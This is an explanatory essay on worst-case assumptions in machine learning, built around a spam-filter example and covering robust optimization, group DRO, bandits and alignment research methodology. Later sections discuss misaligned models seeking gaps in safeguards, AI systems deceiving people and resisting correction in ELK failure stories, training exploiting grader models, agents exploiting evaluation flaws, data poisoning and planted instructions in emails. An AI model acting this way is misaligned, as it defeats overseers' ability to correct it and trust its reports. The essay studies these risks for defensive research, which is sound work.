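While the mix of mail stays the same, B makes 2.6 more errors than A in every 100 emails. If strangers sent all the mail, B would make 28 fewer. B makes fewer errors on average once strangers send more than about 18% of the mail, so whether its extra errors on the current mix are worth accepting depends on how far the mix might change.

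B also needs more data. With 10,000 emails, Hoeffding's inequality puts a fixed filter's measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. Only 1,000 of those emails come from strangers, so for them the margin is 4.3 points. To reduce that margin to 1.4 points, the designer would have to collect 100,000 emails. Other kinds of protection need extra data too. On uncorrupted normal data, the median needs about 57% more examples than the mean for the same precision.

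### Training against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, means training for the lowest worst-case risk over a set of distributions near the empirical one, P̂:

choose θ to minimize [ max of R(θ, Q) over all distributions Q within a chosen distance of P̂ ]

The chosen distance is called the radius. At a radius of zero, DRO is the same as ERM. A larger radius covers bigger shifts but makes the learner prepare for less plausible ones. The way the designer measures distance determines what the adversary can do within the radius.

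Under one family of measures, the f-divergences, the adversary can reweight the training examples but can't add new ones. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) explains that this is because f-divergences can't compare distributions that cover different points. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting game, in which the adversary gives each training example i a weight rᵢ. The weights can't be negative and must average 1, and the average of f(rᵢ) can't exceed the radius δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0.

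A common choice is f(r) = (r − 1)². Against a filter with error rate e, the adversary raises the weight of every misclassified email and lowers the weight of the rest. The largest increase that the radius allows gives

worst-case error = e + √(δ × e × (1 − e))

until the result reaches 100%. For the two filters, this comes to:

| Radius δ | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 11.2% |
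| 0.1 | 13.2% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 36.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Filter A has the lower worst-case error at every radius until both filters reach 100%, even though B is much better with email from strangers. This adversary can raise the weight of the individual emails a filter gets wrong, rather than of a whole group, and B gets more emails wrong. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO with f-divergences in general ranks classifiers exactly as their ordinary error rates do, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

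That result is for the 0-or-1 loss, which is hard to minimize directly, so in practice designers train with a smoother substitute. DRO can then produce a different filter from ERM. Hu and colleagues show that DRO behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. With unlimited data and no restriction on the class of filters, DRO still produces the best classifier for the training distribution. They conclude that with limited data, the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification, because it makes the filter sensitive to outliers.

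For example, if 1% of the training labels are wrong, the true rule appears to err on exactly those emails, and at δ = 1 the adversary can raise their share of the total weight to about 11%. DRO thus increases the influence of unusual examples, the opposite of what robust statistics does. Using DRO to protect the filter against a shift in the mix may therefore make it more vulnerable to bad training data.

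The Wasserstein version of DRO lets the adversary move the data up to a limit on the average distance, so the adversary can create inputs that nobody has observed. Suppose suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every email correctly. Reweighting the emails does no harm, because there are no errors to emphasize. But a Wasserstein adversary can push the emails nearest the threshold across it. An average move of 0.0001 produces an error rate of 2%, and an average move of 0.01 produces 20%.

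This makes the Wasserstein version suitable for guarding against small changes to test inputs. But the result depends heavily on the radius, and the training data can't show how far future inputs will move. Searching for the worst movement also adds computing time.

### Protecting the worst group

Designers can get more useful protection by giving the adversary less freedom. In group DRO, the designer divides the training data into groups, and the adversary may choose any mixture of them. The worst mixture is always the highest-loss group alone, so the learner minimizes that group's loss. In the example, a learner using group DRO would choose filter B.

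Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three data sets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
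- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. For these networks, group DRO raised the worst group's test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. A network that makes no training errors has no poorly classified group for the adversary to choose, so it meets the objectives of both ERM and group DRO.

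Group DRO did much better when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks could memorize the small groups. The table compares it with fully trained ERM:

| Data set | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

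Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47 points. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large weights in the network gave an even better trade-off than early stopping. It lowered average accuracy by less than a point, to 96.6%, and gave 84.6% accuracy in the worst group. Neither technique helped ERM's worst groups much, and on Waterbirds early stopping reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy to 6.7%. When a network can't fit every example, ERM leaves errors on the ones that affect the average least.

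Even with group DRO and the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term is larger for small groups, so training gives them more weight.

A much simpler method does nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded training examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, then ran ordinary ERM on the rest. On CelebA, this leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the data. They compared seven methods on the three data sets above and a fourth, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. They tried 50 random combinations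 of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, mean of four data sets | Minutes per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 39 |
| Reweighting the groups equally | 78.4% | 33 |
| Discarding data to equalize the groups | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and no other method passed 70%. On the other three data sets, discarding data was slightly better on average, though the differences were within the margin of error. Discarding data helps because it removes the misleading pattern. If half the waterbirds in the training data appear on land, the background doesn't help a network classify the birds. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for a type of linear classifier when the features have heavy tails, meaning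 extreme values are fairly common.

ERM also did far better here than in the earlier experiments, with 79.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group instead of 41.1%. A likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings, including when to stop training, by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9. A designer can therefore get much of the protection by labelling the groups in a modest validation set and still training with ERM.

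These experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer models. But the reason group DRO failed at first applies to any model that fits its training data perfectly. The training loss is then near zero in every group, so the adversary can't raise it by giving some groups more weight.

### Can a model prepare for a domain it has never seen?

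Group DRO protects groups that appear in the training data. In domain generalization, the learner trains on data from several sources, called domains, and has to do well on a new one. It might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classify sketches.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialized methods on seven image collections. The study held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When settings were chosen using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, the best specialized method 67.2%, and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

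Their version of ERM also outperformed the earlier published results they compared it with. They suspected this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and training on randomly altered copies of the images, and they didn't rule out that the same changes could help other methods. Two years later, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported a similar result, with ERM averaging 63.3% over five of the collections and group DRO averaging 60.9%.

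These figures are averages over domains, so they measure the loss in average accuracy from group DRO better than its benefit, which should appear in the worst domain. On most of the collections group DRO was within two points of ERM, but on DomainNet, the hardest of them, it scored 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%.

One possible explanation is that specialized methods fit the training data less well. Many of them minimize the training loss plus a penalty for patterns that differ between domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that this compromise can raise the training loss enough to hurt performance in every domain, including the new one. It proposes minimizing the penalty without raising the training loss.

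The designer can also protect against less than the worst case. Quantile risk minimization seeks the lowest error level that a model can stay at or below in a chosen share of domains, such as 90%. If a model errs on 5% of examples in nine domains and 40% in the tenth, its average error is 8.5% and its worst-case error is 40%, but its error at the 90% level is only 5%. This method avoids sacrificing accuracy in other domains to protect against one unusual domain, provided that the designer can tolerate failure there. A collection with four or six domains is too small to show whether the method works.

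Results on Colored MNIST suggest that information about the new domain matters more than the choice of algorithm. In this set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label, but the relationship changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization, designed for such cases, looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training domains, it scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. When they chose settings using the test domain, it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. A designer who doesn't know how the new domain will differ can't count on that gain.

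### Paying to guard the wrong facet

Filter B in the first example has a guaranteed error rate of at most 12% for any mix of regular contacts and strangers. Now suppose the mix stays the same, but the regular contacts' newsletters become unwelcome, which reverses the correct label of 10% of their mail. If each filter had been as accurate on those emails as on the rest, A's average error rises to 14.4% and B's to 16.0%. B's error now exceeds the guaranteed limit and is still higher than A's on average.

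In tables of records about people and events, changes in how labels relate to inputs seem to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as training a model in one US state to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then testing it in another. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In more than 80% of them, most of the loss came from such a change. Methods that guard only against covariate shift can't prevent that loss.

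A larger study found the same pattern in 7,650 pairs from three sets of census data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), changes in how labels relate to inputs are more common in tables, while changes in the inputs dominate in images. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, but a row of census data leaves out much that affects a person's income.

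Liu and colleagues also compared 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations. DRO methods were competitive in three of seven test settings and did worse in the others, and their results varied widely with their configuration. Tuning them on a little data from the new place improved their results. Methods that combine many decision trees did well in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy in the new place as other methods did. They seem to have done well there mainly because they fitted the original data better.

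The most effective remedy in Liu and colleagues' study was adding a missing column to the data. A model trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and the errors suggested that language might be involved. Adding each person's English proficiency reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the remedy addressed one particular shift. The researchers also found that 250 labelled examples from the kinds of people most affected helped more than 250 chosen at random.

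### Computing the worst case

Worst-case training doesn't always take longer. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, a pass over the data took 39 minutes with either group DRO or ERM. It takes longer when the adversary's options are harder to combine.

Imagine a digit classifier that has to cope with four kinds of image corruption. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) reduces this problem to ordinary training:

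1. Give each kind of corruption a weight.
2. Train a network in the ordinary way to do well on the weighted average of the four.
3. Increase the weights of the corruptions on which the network does badly, using an update like Hedge's.
4. Return to step 2, and keep every network.

Here the adversary runs Hedge and the learner responds by training a network each round. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound means that after 100 rounds the adversary's average result is within about 0.08 of the best it could have had with fixed weights. If ordinary training finds the best network each round, a network picked at random from the 100 has a worst-case expected loss within the same gap of the best possible. But the designer must train 100 networks instead of one, and halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

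The solution involves keeping all the networks. Suppose one network misclassifies 40% of blurred images and no rotated ones, while another does the reverse. Each has a worst-case error of 40%, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected error of 20% on both kinds of image. Finding a single model with the best worst case is NP-hard in general, even if ordinary training always finds the best answer. With most standard losses, though, the designer can average the networks' predictions. In the experiments, the averaged predictions had a worst-case loss between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on the set of corruptions, whereas the individual networks had losses of about 1.3. The method also clearly beat training on an equal mixture of corruptions.

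Adversarial training is the usual defence against small changes to images. Before each update, it searches for the permitted change that most increases the current network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. If that search takes ten steps, each as long as an ordinary update, training takes about 11 times as long.

### Does resistance to small changes have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained image classifiers have generally been less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is inherent in the problem or caused by defects in current data and methods. A simple example shows how it could be inherent.

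Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. Ear shape indicates the right animal in 95% of images, and small pixel changes can't alter ear shape. The images also contain 100 faint textures that vary independently, each with an average value of 0.2 in cats and −0.2 in dogs and a standard deviation of 1. One texture alone is nearly useless, but their average identifies the right animal 97.7% of the time, and the best combination of ear shape and textures does so 99.2% of the time.

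An adversary that can shift each texture by 0.4 can give a cat exactly the textures of a dog. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only textures then falls from 97.7% to 2.3%, while one that uses only ears stays at 95%. To do better than 95% on unaltered images, a classifier must sometimes overrule the ears when the textures disagree with them. If it does so in 20% of the images where the ears are misleading, it gains at most one point of accuracy. But the adversary can create the same disagreement in any image where the ears are right, so the classifier will overrule them in 20% of those images too and lose 19 points under attack. More data or a larger network wouldn't change this tradeoff.

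The trade-off disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every cat image differs from every dog image by more than twice the change the adversary can make. A rule that gives each image the label of the nearest real one is then right on both altered and unaltered images. In that case, any loss of accuracy comes from too few examples, an unsuitable class of models or a poor training method.

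The dispute is therefore partly about which case real images resemble. People rarely change their minds about a photograph because of tiny changes to its pixels, which suggests that an accurate and robust rule exists for many everyday tasks. But a learner may not be able to find such a rule from the available data, so protection could still reduce accuracy in practice even if the trade-off isn't inherent.

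### When protection is nearly free

In some bandit problems, where the learner sees only the result of the arm it picks, an algorithm can protect against the worst case and still do almost as well on ordinary data as a method designed for such data. If each arm's losses are random with a fixed mean, good algorithms for two arms have regret of order (ln T)/Δ, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the arms' means. If an adversary sets the losses, the best possible regret for K arms is of order √(KT).

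Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. With two arms and a gap Δ of 0.1, (ln T)/Δ is 138, but with a gap of 0.01 it is 1,382, close to the √(KT) value of 1,414. A designer therefore gains most from assuming random losses when one arm is clearly better.

That assumption can be dangerous. UCB1, a standard algorithm for random losses, picks the arm that looks best after a generous allowance for uncertainty. Thompson sampling, also standard, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) constructs environments in which the regret of both grows almost in proportion to T. In these environments, the gap between the arms stays fixed, but the general level of losses changes over time.

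Their own algorithm, Tsallis-INF, does well in both settings without knowing which one it is in:

1. Keep an estimate of each arm's total loss.
2. Pick each arm with probability 4 / [η × (its estimate − x)]². Here x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the current round.
3. Divide the observed loss by the probability of picking that arm, and add the result to the arm's estimate. The division makes up for the rounds in which the learner didn't see the arm's loss.

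Hedge's probabilities fall exponentially as an arm gets worse, whereas these fall only as the inverse square of the difference. Roughly, for random losses with η = 2/√t, the worse of two arms has an estimate about Δt higher after t rounds, so the learner picks it with probability of about 1/(Δ²t). Each such pick adds Δ to the loss on average, so the expected extra loss is about 1/(Δt) in round t and about (ln T)/Δ over T rounds. With a gap of 0.1, the learner still tries the worse arm about 1% of the time after 10,000 rounds. This continued testing also helps it notice if an adversary makes that arm the better one.

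*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) gives a newer proof of the combined guarantee, but the constants in such guarantees can be large. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves bounds of 32√((K − 1)T) for adversarial losses and 256(1 + ln T)/Δ for two arms with random losses. With two arms, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, the bounds are 32,000 and about 38,000, so the bound for random losses is no better than the adversarial one. Zimmert and Seldin proved tighter bounds for a refined version of the algorithm, within a factor of 2 of the best possible regret on random losses over the long run and within a factor of 15 against an adversary. In their experiments with random losses averaging close to 0.5, the algorithm did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1.

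Worst-case protection sacrifices so little performance in this setting because the learner gets feedback in every round and can correct itself. A classifier that has to be finished before the shift occurs can't do that. Even adapting to the new data can hurt performance when there are no labels. Steinhardt and Liang found that their adapted model did worse than the original at small distortions.

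Bandit learners can't get every guarantee in both settings either. Zimmert and Seldin's result is for pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that has the lowest expected total loss, not the arm that turns out best in a particular run. Auer and Chiang had already proved that no algorithm can combine the best rate for random losses with the best high-probability guarantee against an adversary. A learner also can't get the best rates in both settings when its only task is to identify the best arm at the end.

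## When is it reasonable to assume the worst about part of the environment?

Some people assume the worst because they expect it to happen, and others because they find it useful to work on that case even though they don't expect it. A designer who says that spammers will find every weak spot in a filter is predicting what spammers will do, but a cryptographer can assume that someone reads every message without believing that anyone does. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris credits this distinction to Mary Phuong. He lists six reasons for worst-case assumptions, each of which commits the person who gives it to a different claim. He thinks people in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) often confuse these reasons.

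| Reason | What the person has to defend |
|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | An opponent exists and is able to find the bad cases |
| Most options are bad, though nothing selects for badness | Bad options are common among those likely to come up |
| You want a general solution | The problem still has a solution under the pessimistic assumption |
| Effort matters most in worse worlds | Extra work changes the outcome more there than in the world you expect |
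| Many unlikely failures add up | There are enough of them, and any one would do serious harm |
| People plan too optimistically | This plan resembles others that went wrong |

The cryptographer wants a general solution, so she can keep assuming a constant eavesdropper even if she agrees that one is far-fetched. If no method works against such an eavesdropper, she learns that she has to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

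The argument about effort can support optimistic assumptions as well as pessimistic ones. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progresses. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A little progress therefore helps about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced world as in a nearly hopeless or nearly safe one. Someone who expects success should work on worlds that are worse than expected, and someone who expects failure should work on better ones. The benefit also has to be weighted by each world's probability, so a balanced world deserves less attention than a nearly hopeless or nearly safe one if it is 100 times less likely.

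Unlikely failures add up. If 100 independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%. Preventing one of them lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point, but preventing 50 lowers it to just under 40%.

One reviewer called the post "relatively banal" and complained that it had no clear line of thought and listed replies to sceptics without explaining any deep difference between the reasons. Another reader said it had cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. The reviewer's criticism fits the point about optimistic planning, which the post covers in one sentence. It is less fair to the distinction between an opponent and bad luck, because this changes how one calculates the risk.

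### Does anything search for the bad cases?

Suppose a spam filter wrongly passes one spam wording in 10,000. If senders choose their wording without regard to the filter, one spam message in 10,000 gets through. A spammer who can test 50,000 random wordings has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then send it to everyone. Making such wordings ten times rarer cuts the share of untested spam that gets through tenfold, but a spammer who tests ten times as many wordings has the same chance of finding one as before.

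Shlegeris applies this distinction to AI systems. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals that its designers didn't intend, may search for any gap in their safeguards, so closing nine gaps out of ten achieves little if the model can find the tenth. The training process, however, doesn't search for misaligned models. Even if a misaligned model could pass every test, the risk from a single training run is one in 1,000 if only one run in 1,000 would produce such a model.

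The relevant quantity is how often training would produce a misaligned model. Counting every possible setting of θ equally would repeat the mistake of Wolpert's uniform average, because training is much more likely to produce some settings than others.

Training can still act as an opponent to whatever grades the model, as the research nonprofit FAR.AI discusses in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment methods use a helper model to score or check the main one. If the helper's score is the training signal, training rewards any output that the helper wrongly scores highly, just as the spammer keeps any wording that gets through. FAR.AI rates the main model's incentive to exploit the helper as high in this case, low when the main model only imitates human demonstrations, and medium when the helper only audits a model. Even an audit creates some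 pressure to exploit the helper if researchers keep only the runs that pass. These ratings are subjective, but in 2026 several reports described AI agents exploiting flaws in their evaluations.

### Worst-case research in alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a training method that works whatever neural networks learn. In *My research methodology*, he describes alternating between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which the resulting AI deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method. He thinks this may be easier than studying real networks, because inventing a failure in a simple imagined case is much faster than working out how a large network behaves.

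In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a game between a "builder", who proposes methods, and a "breaker", who looks for ways they fail. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan and choosing a plan whose result looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The builder wants the AI to report what it knows about such tricks.

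The game starts like this:

1. The builder adds a "reporter" to the AI, which answers questions using the AI's own predictions. People train it on simple cases where they know the right answers.
2. The breaker describes a reporter that instead says what a person watching the video would believe. It gives the same answers as an honest reporter in every training case, and differs only when the video fools people.
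3. The builder adds harder cases, in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool the others, then supplies the true answers.
4. The breaker describes a reporter that draws the best conclusions a person could draw from the video and the plan. It sees through human tricks but misses any that rely on facts people don't know.

As in the no-free-lunch theorems, the training data don't determine the answers to cases unlike them. But the breaker's story must be physically and logically possible, the answer must be clearly wrong, and the AI must know that it is wrong. Christiano rejected one of his own stories because it required a computer to run a detailed physical simulation that included itself, though a modified version survived. The method is therefore a form of partial specification, in which the breaker controls what the network learns.

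Christiano and colleagues justify assuming the worst by arguing that it is dangerous to rely on experience. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another.

The main objection is that a good enough method may not exist. Christiano concedes that this "may just be an impossible task" and puts the chance of finding a method that seems to work at 25–50%. If he gets stuck, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. He also counts a clear explanation of why the problem is impossible as a kind of success. Steinhardt raised the same objection in the 2021 discussion and thought that many experimental findings would still hold as AI advanced.

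Christiano's willingness to add assumptions partly answers Steinhardt. But rejecting a method because of one story of how it could fail doesn't show how often it would fail in practice. By Shlegeris's argument, that frequency matters when nothing selects for the failure. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. A later project page, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still describes the problem as a lack of "surefire ways" to understand what trained models believe.

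### Can we infer what people want from what they do?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function, which describes what they want. People make mistakes, so the program also has to allow for the way they turn wants into actions, including their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner and prove that this alignment problem is unsolvable if an adversary can choose any planner.

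Imagine a woman who deletes a charity's newsletter every month without opening it. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants to delete it and does what she wants.
- She wants to keep it and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and deletes it out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Watching a person for longer doesn't help a program infer her reward function, because the proof already assumes that the program has full information about what she would do in every situation.

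Suppose a program handles 100 emails on her behalf and loses a point for each one it keeps or deletes against her wishes. If her wishes could be anything, a program with a deterministic rule could lose all 100 points, and one that tosses a coin loses 50 on average. In general, for any program, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this either. A complete account of the woman's wishes and mistakes determines what she does. With a few more lines, we can turn it into a silly account by working out what she will do and then assuming she wants exactly that. The silly account is therefore never much longer than the sensible one. Reversing two signs in the sensible account gives another of about the same length, in which all her wishes are reversed and she always acts against them.

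Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible account is much longer than the silly ones. It has to state how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about length assumes a programming language in which the small additions are short, which is a mild requirement.

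Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. These assumptions serve as an inductive bias.

Later work avoids the result by limiting the errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most research assumes people are neutral about risk and discount future rewards at a constant rate, although people often care about risk. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the assumed behaviour more realistic. Researchers can add known biases by hand or learn biases from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Learning them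 still requires an initial assumption. In one early attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the program starts with a model of noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often, and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent.

Even with the planner fixed, many reward functions can fit the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that under noisy rationality, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits any behaviour. If the woman deletes the newsletter 80% of the time, rewards of −0.22 for deleting and −1.61 for keeping reproduce her choices exactly. We can't tell from these rewards whether she cares about the newsletter itself or about what happens afterwards, such as having a tidy inbox.

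Varying the environment can separate such explanations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that an agent's behavior in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects determines its rewards, up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also varies an agent's environment and assumes the agent is nearly optimal. Varying the environment works only if the planner stays the same or changes in a known way. If an adversary could choose a different planner for each environment, the second environment would add no information.

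Other researchers accept some ambiguity and work out its limits. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same and so cannot be detected by observing it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) looks for the set of actions an agent might take in new situations, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

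A person's errors can help an observer infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from them than from the rational person.

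### Does the assumed attacker exist?

An adversary can also be a poor guide because it resembles no real opponent. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized work that aimed to secure classifiers against small changes to test inputs. They found well over fifty papers that gave the attacker a random example and allowed only slight changes to it. They found no compelling case of a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes undetectable.

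The usual example of an attack was a stop sign that someone subtly alters to confuse self-driving cars. An attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. Spammers usually don't need their email to resemble an existing one, so they can write it from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement.

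Gilmer and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, who moves first, and whether the contest repeats. If spammers settle on a method before the filter's designer builds it, the designer can collect examples and train on them. But if spammers can test the finished filter, they can keep changing their method, and old examples may not help.

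The standard assumption can also make the attacker too strong, because it often gives the attacker full access to a network's weights. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) say in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that limited access is sometimes more realistic. If an attacker can only submit a few inputs and see the results, a practical defence may be possible.

Accidents can also produce difficult inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues mention stop signs printed on shirts and signs that a traffic officer holds upside down. They suggest that training against adversaries might help with unusual events too. But no one chooses accidental inputs to be as confusing as possible, so a designer who only worries about accidents should ask how common each case is.

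Language models need more worst-case protection in some uses than in others. A model that summarizes a company's own files may rarely receive hostile input. Some users of a public chatbot want it to break its rules, and an agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter instructions that an outsider planted in them. Attackers can also plant text in the training data, as the poisoning experiments showed.

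In 2023, FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine-learning system that did a non-trivial task. Researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, 97% of the time, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Language models also remained vulnerable after being trained to resist attacks. FAR.AI put the chance that researchers would prevent catastrophic exploits before AI transformed society at 20%, and the chance that they never would at 35%. These estimates are subjective and predate current models. They also concern what attackers can do, not their motives, so a designer still has to find out who has a reason to attack a particular system.

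### Four questions for the spam filter

Before leaving a facet to an adversary, a designer can ask four questions:

1. Does anything select for bad values of it?
2. Is the problem still solvable if an adversary sets it?
3. Can the designer check the remaining assumptions?
4. What happens if those assumptions fail?

For the spam filter's five facets, the answers are roughly these:

| Facet | Does anything select for bad values? | Still solvable? | Can the designer check the rest? | If the assumptions fail |
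|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, spammers test their messages | Only with a limit on rewriting | Partly, by paying people to attack the filter | Spam gets through until someone notices |
| Mix of senders | Usually not | Yes, if the designer knows the groups | Yes, by counting senders and labelling a sample | Errors rise, mostly in some groups |
| Training labels | Yes, if spammers can submit them | Yes, if few labels are false | Mostly, by relabelling a random sample | A bad filter can look good in tests |
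| Order of arrival | Sometimes | Yes, if the goal is low regret | Yes, by counting each rule's errors | Every rule on the list may do badly |
| Meaning of "spam" | Usually not | Not if it can change without limit | Only with new labels | The filter hides mail that people want |

In spam filtering, it is most reasonable to assume the worst about the wording of messages. Any limit on the spammer's changes should come from what the message has to deliver, such as a readable offer and a working link, since a spammer has no reason to stop after changing three characters. Testing can expose weaknesses in the filter but can't prove that it is strong. For example, Gilmer and colleagues report that later attacks showed 18 proposed image defences to be less robust than their inventors had claimed.

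The mix of senders usually changes by accident, so it matters how likely a change is. If strangers might soon send much more of the mail, or if their messages include job offers that the owner must not miss, lowering the error rate on strangers' mail is worth some extra errors on other mail. Otherwise the designer can use empirical risk minimization (ERM) and watch for changes in the mix.

The right assumption about training labels depends on who supplies them. If anyone with an account can press "not spam", the designer should allow for some false labels and limit how many each account can contribute. Checking 400 random emails is enough to notice that 5% of the labels are false. But if an attacker has planted 250 emails among a million, a sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, so the designer needs another defence against triggers that appear in so few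 emails.

A designer who assumes that emails arrive in an adversarial order gives up fairly little if the filter learns the true label after each one. Hedge guarantees low regret whether or not spammers time their messages to fool the filter, and the designer can see from the error counts whether any rule on the list is good enough.

The designer should assume that the meaning of "spam" changes slowly, and keep asking readers for new labels. Clicks are easier to collect, but they have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A reader who deletes a newsletter may dislike it, or may have meant to save it. The designer has to assume that most clicks match what readers want, and can check this by asking a few readers.

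The answers also depend on what the filter protects. If a disguised advertisement reaches an inbox, the recipient deletes it and the designer retrains the filter. If the filter protects an AI agent that can pay invoices, one disguised message could cause an irreversible loss. The designer should then assume a more capable attacker and require a person to approve large payments in case the filter fails.
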